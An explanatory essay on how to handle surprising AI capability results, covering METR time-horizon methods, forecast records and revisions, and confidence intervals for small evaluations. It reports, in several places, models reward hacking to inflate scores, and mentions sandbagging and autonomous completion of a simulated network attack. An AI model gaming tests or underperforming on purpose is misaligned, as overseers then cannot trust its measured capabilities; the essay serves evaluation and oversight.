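# How to respond to surprising AI capability results

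## What a surprising capability result is, and the two ways to get it wrong

In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. The longest task the model could complete half the time would take a human about 11 hours if METR counted the runs in which the model cheated as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

A surprising capability result is a test result above or below the range its recipients expected. Either the number is an artefact, meaning that something in the test produced it, or the number is right and the expectation was wrong. Recipients can therefore err by believing an artefact or by explaining away an accurate result.

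### How a capability evaluation works

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. It includes the tasks, tools, scoring and reporting. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's procedure, which is a good one to work through because so many arguments about AI progress rely on it.

METR starts with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a success criterion that a program can check. A language model only produces text, so the tester puts it inside a harness (METR says "scaffold"), which is software that supplies prompts, tools, memory and retries, and controls the loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. The tester then tries to draw out the system's best performance, a step called elicitation. METR does this on a small development set of tasks, where it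 picks a harness and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the system six independent times on each task in a larger, separate test set, for about 1,000 runs in all. Each run has a limit on time and on tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

Every run leaves a transcript, a log of what the model wrote and did. Language models, keyword searches and people check the runs for cheating, which means scoring by exploiting a gap between what a task's designers wanted to measure and what they built. Many researchers call this reward hacking. METR calculates a result only after several human reviewers have decided the suspicious cases. This process takes at least a week or two.

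Almost every choice made in running an evaluation can change the score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated cyberattacks when the harness used compaction, which preserves the relevant context as a run grows long. OpenAI has a stake in that argument, since it wants evaluators to run its models in its own harness, Codex. But the playbook also cites the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still climbing at the largest budget it tried.

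### From a thousand runs to one number

METR summarizes its runs as a time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are rather than how long the model works, and AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

To put the tasks on a scale, METR pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (Where it has no reliable times it uses expert estimates, or times from quality checks.) Then, for each model, it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If *t* is the length of a task, *h* the horizon and *b* the steepness of the fall, the chance of success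 is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

which equals one half when *t* = *h*.

An invented example shows how much the horizon depends on the longest tasks. Suppose *b* is 1 and a model succeeds in 60% of its runs on eight-hour tasks. The curve through that point has a horizon of 8 × 0.6/0.4, or 12 hours. If a more lenient reviewer accepts some doubtful runs and the success rate rises to 90%, the horizon becomes 8 × 0.9/0.1, or 72 hours. A real fit uses all the tasks and estimates the steepness too, so the horizon won't change this neatly, but re-scoring a few runs on the longest tasks can still change it by days. There were few tasks that long. In January METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite.

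The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum post with published code, carried that uncertainty through METR's calculation. If the times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, a bias that might change it. METR's own choices also matter. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical model that had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The trend is therefore much more certain than any single point on it, including the one point that a surprising result usually consists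 of.

### Why a score is not the capability

A score records how one model did on one set of tasks, with one harness and one budget. The capability is what the system could do outside the test. Construct validity is how well the score reflects that capability. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, explained in an early 2025 call for research proposals that high scores should go with high real-world performance in the domain, and low scores with low performance.

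METR acknowledges that its own tasks fall short of this. They are tidier than most paid work, and the people it times start them without context, as a new hire would. When METR judged agents' output as a whole instead of by automatic checks, performance dropped substantially. Its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), moves towards messier tasks. One was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

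Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates the gap by comparing the task lengths that benchmarks imply at 80% success with those that OpenAI and Google report from internal work. The benchmark figures were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. I would not rely on the exact multiples, because Naam extrapolated the benchmark figures from a general capability index and adjusted OpenAI's figure himself. Part of the gap also comes from a difference in units, since an expert who knows the project may work up to ten times faster than METR's newcomers. Even after dividing by ten, the benchmark figures are still three or four times longer.

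Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains such an index, found something similar when it gave six models real tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee.

A score can also understate what a system can do. If performance is still rising when the budget runs out, as it was in the AI Security Institute's test, the score is only a lower bound.

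### Where expectations come from

Many expectations come from trend lines. If the horizon doubles every four months, the recent pace reported by Newsroom America, a model with an eight-hour horizon today should be followed by one with a 16-hour horizon in four months and a 64-hour horizon in a year. Expert forecasts are another source, but a shaky one, because they can change with the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey cited by Open Philanthropy, machine-learning experts put even odds on the automation of all tasks by 2048, but on the automation of all occupations only by 2120, 72 years later.

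People also extrapolate from earlier models, and outsiders mostly know the released ones. A developer's hopes can also influence what it expects. A company with a product to sell has reason to hope for a high score, unless that score would cross a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its own policy or the law requires stronger safeguards. Then it also has reason to hope for a low one.

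A case from late 2026 has most of these, though it concerned a company's rate of progress rather than one model's score. Anthropic had set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence came from three internal models stronger than any the public had seen.

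Whether that was surprising depends on whom you ask. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Thezvi himself had expected roughly what METR found, and was surprised mainly that others were surprised. A result is surprising only relative to an expectation, so it matters whose expectation it was and when they formed it.

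### The two errors and what they cost

Suppose a score comes in far above expectation and seems to show a dangerous ability. There are four ways this can end.

| | Recipients believe the result | Recipients do not believe the result |
|---|---|---|
| **The system has the capability** | Correct. The developer adds safeguards before release. | Missed capability. The developer releases, without extra safeguards, a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon. |
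| **The system lacks the capability** | False alarm. The developer withholds a useful model for months, or a legislature writes rules against an ability that does not exist. | Correct. The evaluator repairs the test, and nobody acts on the number. |

The risks are reversed when the score is far *below* expectation. Believing a wrongly low score means missing a capability, and rejecting a correct low score means raising a false alarm. "Be sceptical of surprising results" is therefore a less cautious rule than it sounds. When the score is high, it protects against false alarms but makes missed capabilities more likely, and when the score is low, it does the reverse.

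Governments face both risks. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. The report also says that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those companies accepted the risk of a false alarm to avoid missing a real capability. The tests could not settle whether any of them was responding to a false alarm.

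### Surprises that run high and surprises that run low

The direction of a surprise is a clue to what may have gone wrong. Cheating inflates scores. OpenAI cites METR's evaluation of its model GPT-5.4, where the first pass gave a time horizon of roughly 13 hours and human review of the successes cut it to about 6. Scores are also inflated by contamination, where the model saw the questions or answers in training or can look them up during the test, and by task environments that leave the solution in a hidden file.

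Low scores have other common causes. The model may refuse the task because of its safeguards, or the task may be impossible because a file is missing or the scoring program rejects correct answers. The harness may lack something the model needs, or the budget may run out before the model finishes. The model may also be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, which is harder to establish because it requires evidence about the model's reasons as well as its answers.

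A score can also match expectations while containing faults of both kinds. If evaluators check only surprising results, they won't look for those faults. This is a good reason to follow OpenAI's advice and review samples for such faults every time an assessment runs.

### Who receives the result, and what they can check

The developer can check a surprising result most thoroughly. It can rerun the test with a different harness or budget, search its training data for the questions, compare the score with those of its unreleased models, and watch the system at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The estimates differ widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. No outsider could have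 produced these figures or can easily confirm them, and the developer has the largest stake in the result.

An outside evaluator has less at stake but sees only what the developer lets it see. For the Anthropic study, METR could check the claim against internal test scores, data on training and interviews with staff, which is unusually deep access. It could publish its main conclusions, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the outset that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore mostly have to trust METR's judgement.

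The UK government can have its AI Security Institute test models directly, but a ministry with no such body works from other people's reports. It can see whether a report states the harness, the budget and the checks for cheating, and it can ask for what is missing, but it cannot rerun the tests.

For all of them the work falls into the same order:

1. Record a forecast before the test.
2. Establish how far the result lies outside it.
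3. Look for faults that could have produced the score.
4. Revise beliefs by as much as the evidence warrants.
5. Decide what to do while doubt remains.
6. Report the result and let outsiders check it.
7. Settle what governments should do about it.

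## Recording a forecast before the test and revising it afterwards

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, forecast METR's longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 and her 80th about 40. Five weeks later METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 14.5 hours, which a correction in March lowered to about 12. With ten months of the year left, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too conservative.

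The best model in January had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra's footnotes show that she could have drawn many different forecasts from that number, depending on which past period she extrapolated.

| Trend extrapolated | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| Rule of thumb, two doublings a year | 6 months | 20 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
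| 2025 alone | about 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Any of these could pass for "the trend". People who had written nothing down could look at the February result and pick the bottom row to say that things were roughly on schedule, or the top row to say that the result was so far out of line that the test must be broken. They could do either without being dishonest. People who know how something turned out tend to remember having expected it, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

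Cotra took the faster trend seriously in January but admits she never did the calculation that gives 43 hours. Because she had published a forecast of 24 hours, she could see that it was wrong and trace the error to her reliance on the rule of thumb.

A written forecast also makes it harder to change the standard or dismiss the test after seeing the result. This applies both to a developer that has named the score at which it would add safeguards and to a critic who has named the score that would count as real progress.

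### What to write down

A forecast of "the score" is too vague to check. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, sets out what a benchmark result depends on:

Y = h<sub>b,v</sub>(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* the benchmark and *v* its version, *p* the prompting or harness, *r* the budget, *j* the scoring method and ε the error. If the forecaster names only the benchmark, people can argue about everything else afterwards.

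The version matters more than one might think. METR gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025, 5 hours 20 minutes on its enlarged task suite in January, and about 4.9 hours after the March correction. The model was the same throughout. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both suites and found that one doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. On that estimate, an eightfold rise in old units would be a twelvefold rise in new ones. (Seven systems are few, and the 95% interval for the 1.2 runs from 1.02 to 1.39.)

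The scoring rule can matter even more. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11 hours when cheating counted as failure, which is below Cotra's 20th percentile, and 270 hours or more when cheating counted as success, which is nearly seven times her 80th percentile. A forecast therefore needs to specify the scoring rule, as well as the harness and token budget, which can also change the result. If the developer hasn't settled the token budget, it is better to make separate forecasts for two possible budgets than a single forecast that specifies neither.

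Forecasters should also check that the test can register the result they expect. METR trusts its measurements only up to 16 hours. Cotra's median was well above that, and her 80th percentile was beyond the longest task in the suite, which takes less than 30 hours. A forecast like hers needs a fallback that people can still score, such as the share of the longest tasks that a model solves.

The forecast should also give its interval in numbers. In early 2026 Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45%. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) recommends adding an option below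 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. METR also objected to the framing, since the survey's key table was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but needed evidence from outside Anthropic's report to reach that conclusion.

The last item is the result that would change a decision. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models and checked by researchers, advises governments to set explicit triggers for reassessment. It suggests two: AI systems that complete multi-week software projects on their own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. Either would mean revising plans that assume slow progress.

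Both of those triggers respond to high results, but evaluators need one for low results too. They can commit in advance to rechecking the harness and the budget if the score falls below a chosen threshold, before anyone cites the result as evidence of safety.

### A worked example: from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

Suppose that an evaluator had wanted a forecast for Opus 4.6 before METR tested it. If horizons double every *D* months, a model released Δt months after one with horizon *h*₀ should have a horizon of

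h = h₀ × 2^(Δt/D)

A forecast for Opus 4.6 can start from METR's corrected figure of about 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months later, and the trend since 2024 was a doubling about every four months, so the forecast is 4.9 × 2^(2.5/4), or about 7.6 hours.

METR's corrected value for Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes. An increase from 4.9 to 12 hours is log₂(12/4.9), or 1.29 doublings, compared with 0.63 on the trend. The difference of two thirds of a doubling puts Opus 4.6 a little under three months ahead of the trend.

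Choosing another trend would not have helped much, because over ten weeks a seven-month doubling time gives 6.3 hours and a 3.5-month doubling time gives 8.0. The choice matters more over a year, where it separated Cotra's lowest figure from her highest by a factor of more than three.

Measurement error matters far more. METR says that the choice of tasks alone often leaves a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. For a forecast of 7.6 hours, that gives a range of roughly 4 to 15 hours, which includes 12. The result would have looked like a large miss to a forecaster who had recorded only "7.6 hours", but high and unremarkable to one who had recorded the range. A main contributor to the time-horizon work had warned in January, in a post on its limitations published by METR (2026), that many people overstate the precision of these numbers.

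The choice of tasks can even determine whether a result lands above or below the forecast. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and without them Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes, slightly below the forecast. Most other models' horizons change by only 5 to 10% without those tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop just reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate. METR also says that using only the private tasks would have been reasonable. So unless the forecast specifies the task set, anyone can create or remove a surprise by choosing the tasks afterwards.

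Written out in full, the forecast might have looked like this. The entries under "Decision" are invented, and the range is a rough one.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 on METR's enlarged suite, public tasks included |
| Forecast | 7.6 hours, with a range of 4 to 15 |
| Conditions | The type of harness and the token limit that METR used for Opus 4.5 |
| Scoring | Runs with cheating count as failures |
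| Decision, if high | Above 15 hours, test on longer tasks before release |
| Decision, if low | Below 4 hours, look for refusals, broken tasks and exhausted budgets before relying on the score |

### Forecasts that turned out too low

Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores well before METR's chart existed. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, ran a prize contest to predict the best scores models would reach by June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the forecasters expected 12.7% and models reached 50.3%. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and models reached 67.5%. More recently, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute forecast 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, and models reached 33%.

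One cause is that the trend has changed. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came around the time developers began to train models to reason at length. Growth in METR's horizons sped up by about 40% later that year. A forecaster who averages over a long history will predict too little progress when the trend speeds up. Cotra blames her own miss on this, and thinks she would have done better to extrapolate from the previous year than from the previous seven.

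Others expected the trend to bend the other way. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a paper dated 9 February, fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. The inflection point, where growth stops speeding up, came out at 6 June 2025, eight months in the past. The curve also matched the data more closely than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. (Ge and colleagues warn that the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons.)

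An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve implies a ceiling of less than five hours. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.6, which was around three times that ceiling.

Ge and colleagues did say they were not offering a rigorous forecast. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They also proposed a second model, in which overall ability is the product of a base component and a reasoning component, each with its own S-curve. In that model, the reasoning curve did not reach its inflection point until June 2026. The first curve is still a useful warning, because it had the smallest error of any they tried and the next important data point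 was far off it.

The fastest reversal concerns how well models reason without writing their thoughts down, which matters because many safety measures depend on reading a model's written reasoning. In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) had models answer more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks without written reasoning. The best model, GPT-5.5, had a 50% horizon of just over three minutes, and horizons had been doubling about once a year. In June, their median forecast was that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, but they stressed the substantial uncertainty.

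Three months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and researchers ran it on 37 of those benchmarks. Astra scored 98% or more on ten of them, which is too close to a perfect score to show where its ability ends. The standard fit, which uses the 31 benchmarks with short answers, gave a horizon of two and a half hours, with no meaningful upper limit. To get a more sensible estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail every question. The estimate fell to 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. Dropping the saturated benchmarks instead gave about 9 minutes.

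A fair objection to the imaginary benchmarks is that nobody knows Astra would score zero on them. A critic who looked at its results on the longest real questions thought it might get about half of similar new ones right. But a higher score would raise the estimates, which are all already above the 7 minutes that Gould and Ward expected by 2028. It is unclear how far Astra is ahead of the forecast, because GPT-5.5's own interval ran from under a minute to about an hour.

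### Forecasts that turned out too high

Experts underestimated AI in these cases, but they have also overestimated it, and people talk about those misses less. Grey and Segerie (2025) say in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities "often emerge faster than experts expect" and count this among the things that make every other risk worse.

The clearest example is from February 2026, when someone asked his Twitter followers to guess METR's results for Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex before they were published. The average guess was 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.7 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. METR's corrected values were about 12 hours and 5.8 hours. Both guesses were off by 0.6 of a doubling, too low for Opus 4.6 and too high for GPT-5.3-Codex. Only the Opus 4.6 miss became well known, as an example of experts underestimating AI.

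The forecasters in Steinhardt's contest, who were so wrong about mathematics, somewhat overestimated progress on making image classifiers robust to deliberate tampering. Progress has so far been slower than in *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for "weakly general AI" has at times moved later, though over the long run it has moved earlier.

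Results that match expectations get even less attention. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it found a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and described this as on trend. That match was easy to get, because METR's range ran from 75 to 350 minutes, which is more than two doublings, or about nine months of progress at the recent pace. A model well ahead of the trend or well behind it could have looked much the same.

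The well-known misses by Cotra's forecast, the S-curve and half of the Twitter poll all came from one measurement of one model. Counting them as three separate forecasting failures would be a mistake, because a few more failed runs on METR's longest tasks would have made all three misses smaller.

Selective attention probably exaggerates how often forecasts fall short and by how much, but it is unlikely to account for the whole pattern. Steinhardt and the Forecasting Research Institute fixed their questions before anyone knew the answers, and the forecasts on mathematics and programming were still far too low. Measuring the shortfall properly would require a large set of forecasts collected in advance and scored whatever the outcome. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Until such a set exists, a forecaster has reason to widen the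 upper side of an interval for benchmark scores, but no good basis for a fixed correction such as doubling whatever the experts say.

### Revising a forecast well and badly

Cotra's revision is worth copying in most respects. She left her old numbers visible, said which assumption had failed, and gave a new forecast that horizons on METR's kind of task would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure them. She also said she was keeping her January estimate of a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026.

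It is harder to say whether she moved too far. Starting from 12 hours in early February, doubling every four months gives about 78 hours at the end of December, and doubling every 3.5 months gives about 100. She had therefore switched to the fastest recent rate, partly because of a measurement whose 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She also had evidence from individual tasks. Of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four on every attempt, though METR had timed people on only five of the 19 and estimated the rest. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months.

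The UK's AI Security Institute first estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every eight months, and later shortened that to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Newer models then exceeded even the faster trend. Because each estimate was a number, readers could tell when it was wrong. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has also publicly changed the median dates in its forecasts as results came in.

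Some forecasters, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's panels, have barely changed their long-range forecasts even after benchmark scores came in well above their predictions. This can be reasonable if they think benchmarks are weak evidence about the economy or general ability. But then they should say in advance which results would change their forecasts, because otherwise nobody can tell a considered view from a failure to update.

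Large revisions can be uninformative too. Sarma and colleagues report that in the big survey of machine-learning researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 editions. Framing the question differently can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years. The direction is fairly believable, because prediction markets and models based on computing power moved the same way, but a planner can learn very little from the size of the change.

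A subtler fault is to revise in one direction only. In Anthropic's survey of its staff, five of the 16 at first gave an answer above the lowest option. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It later told METR that one of them had never directly answered the question. The explanations may well be right, and METR saw no sign of strong pressure. But Anthropic didn't follow up with the other eleven, some of whom might have misread the question in the opposite way. Rechecking surprising answers but not reassuring ones biases the final tally towards reassurance, whatever the truth is. Following up with everyone, or with a random sample, would avoid this.

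### Whether the indicators can support forecasts at all

Costa set out to forecast when AI systems would reach certain milestones and concluded that the public record couldn't support such a forecast without strong extra assumptions. Of the 62 systems he selected, only seven had both an estimate of training compute (the amount of calculation that went into training) and a METR time horizon, so anyone who fits a curve relating compute to ability is relying on those seven. Developers of closed models mostly don't publish their compute, and none of the 35 open-weight models in his sample had a horizon.

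The record also depends heavily on one organisation, METR, which produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%) in Costa's audit. By his calculation, this is equivalent to having fewer than two equally sized sources. An error in METR's tasks or curve fitting would affect all 52 results, and adding more models to the chart wouldn't reveal it.

These are serious problems for anyone who wants to name the year in which AI will do some job. Costa says he picked his systems for a particular analysis, so his percentages describe his sample and not the whole field. He concludes that a dated forecast is a claim about a particular version of a particular measurement, with all its conventions, but he doesn't claim that forecasting is impossible.

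A forecast for the next evaluation requires much less. It covers one model on one suite, a few months ahead, and needs no estimate of compute or link between METR's scale and anyone else's. But a change of suite invalidates it. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% stretch in the scale would take about 31 systems measured on both versions of METR's suite, and he had seven. If an evaluator replaces its tasks between the forecast and the test, the forecaster should restate the forecast in the new units before seeing the result, or withdraw it.

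## Testing whether the result is outside the expected range

In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. No model had ever finished it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos did so in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the model then finished it in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

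A gap between two scores, even a doubling of the success rate, means little until someone has checked whether chance could explain it and whether the two numbers measure the same thing. The same is true of a gap between a score and a forecast.

### What ten attempts can establish

A result of 3 successes in 10 attempts could come from a model that completes the attack half the time or from one that completes it one time in eight. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result. For 3 in 10, that range is about 7% to 65%.

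| Model | Attempts finished | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

Fisher's exact test compares two such results directly. The two versions of Mythos finished 9 of their 20 attempts between them. If the versions were equally good, nine successes scattered at random over the 20 attempts would split at least as unevenly as six to three 37% of the time (p = 0.37). For the p-value to fall below the customary 5%, the newer version would have had to finish nine of its ten attempts. Reliably detecting a real rise from 30% to 60% takes more than 40 attempts with each version.

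The six successes alone don't show that the newer version is better, though it may be. AISI had other evidence that it was, since the newer version also finished a second simulated attack, called Cooling Tower, on which the first version had got stuck.

By the same test, even the difference between Opus 4.6's zero completions and Mythos's three could be chance (p = 0.21). But one genuine completion still shows that a model has the ability at least some of the time, because it can't plausibly guess its way through 32 steps of an attack as it could guess the answer to a multiple-choice question. That may be enough for a safety decision. If the true rate were only one in 15, near the bottom of the interval, an attacker who could make 15 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

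Failures are weaker evidence than successes. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 1 in 18 chance of failing ten times in a row, so Opus 4.6's ten failures did not show that it was incapable of the attack. Partial progress is more informative than the number of failures, and Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos.

The test conditions also limit what the completion shows. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

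### Standard errors, and tasks that are not independent

For larger tests the usual measure of chance is the standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, then

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and the 95% interval is *p* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, makes a good example. A score of 79.2% on it has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so the interval is about 3.6 points either way.

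This formula fails on small tests. A model that gets 20 out of 20 has a standard error of zero, which would mean that its true score is certainly 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests where they knew the true score, and found that with 100 questions the formula's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which standard software can calculate, or a simple Bayesian one. For 3 out of 10, the Wilson interval is 11% to 60%. The exact method used in the table above gives a somewhat wider interval because it is more conservative.

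A more common mistake is to count related questions as independent ones. DROP, a reading test, has more than 9,000 questions, but they concern fewer than 600 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will tend to get several of its questions wrong. Miller accounted for this by using clustered standard errors, which made the standard error of one Anthropic model's score three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If that is right, the correct confidence intervals are roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the reported ones.

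METR's roughly 230 tasks are also related, since they belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. Repeated runs on the same task tend to give the same result. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Six runs on one task therefore provide much less information than one run on each of six tasks. METR accounts for this by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the result many times on random redraws of the data. It redraws families first, then tasks within them, then runs, so that its intervals reflect random variation at all three levels.

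Comparing two models on the same tasks can make the interval narrower. If both find the same tasks hard, then a lucky draw of easy tasks helps both, and much of the luck cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. With standard errors SE<sub>A</sub> and SE<sub>B</sub>, and a correlation *r* between the models' scores on individual tasks, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>² − 2r · SE<sub>A</sub> · SE<sub>B</sub> )

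Suppose two models score around 79% on SWE-bench Verified and are four points apart. If their results are treated as unrelated samples, the margin of error on the difference is about five points, so the gap could be chance. If the models' results on individual problems have a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to 3.6 points and the gap exceeds it. An evaluator who publishes only the two averages leaves out the per-problem results needed to calculate this correlation.

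### Many models and many benchmarks

When people look at many results and discuss the most striking one, that result is more likely to be outside its expected range by chance. Suppose a new model is exactly as capable as expected and takes 20 independent tests. The chance that at least one score falls outside its 95% interval is 64%. To reduce this chance, a forecaster can name in advance the one or two tests that matter, or use wider intervals. With 20 tests, 99.75% intervals lower the chance of at least one false surprise to about 5%.

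Ranking many models has a similar effect, known as the winner's curse. The model at the top of a leaderboard is probably both good and lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the luck by repeatedly drawing random samples of tasks, ranking the models on each sample, and measuring how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. Among 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, two tied for first at 79.2%, a score estimated to be about 0.9 points too high. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

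Developers also choose among models that outsiders never see. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite a case in which Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 and released the best. This kind of selection inflates a score less when the variants are alike, because 27 near-copies give far fewer chances for a lucky result than 27 unrelated models. On the leaderboard they audited, though, 391 of 394 claims that one model was better than its neighbour in the ranking lacked statistical support even before the correction for hidden variants, so hidden variants were not the main problem.

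These corrections are large enough to undermine most announcements that a model has "taken the lead", but far too small to account for a jump of 20 or 50 points.

### When the test runs out of hard tasks

A test can only measure the limit of a model's ability if the model fails some of it. AISI has a separate set of shorter cyber tasks, of which six take a human expert eight hours or more and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth too once AISI lifted its limit on tokens. Results like these set a lower bound on a model's time horizon but barely limit how high it could be. AISI keeps the limit at 2.5 million tokens per task so that models sometimes fail, because without it their success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. The published horizons therefore understate what the models can do.

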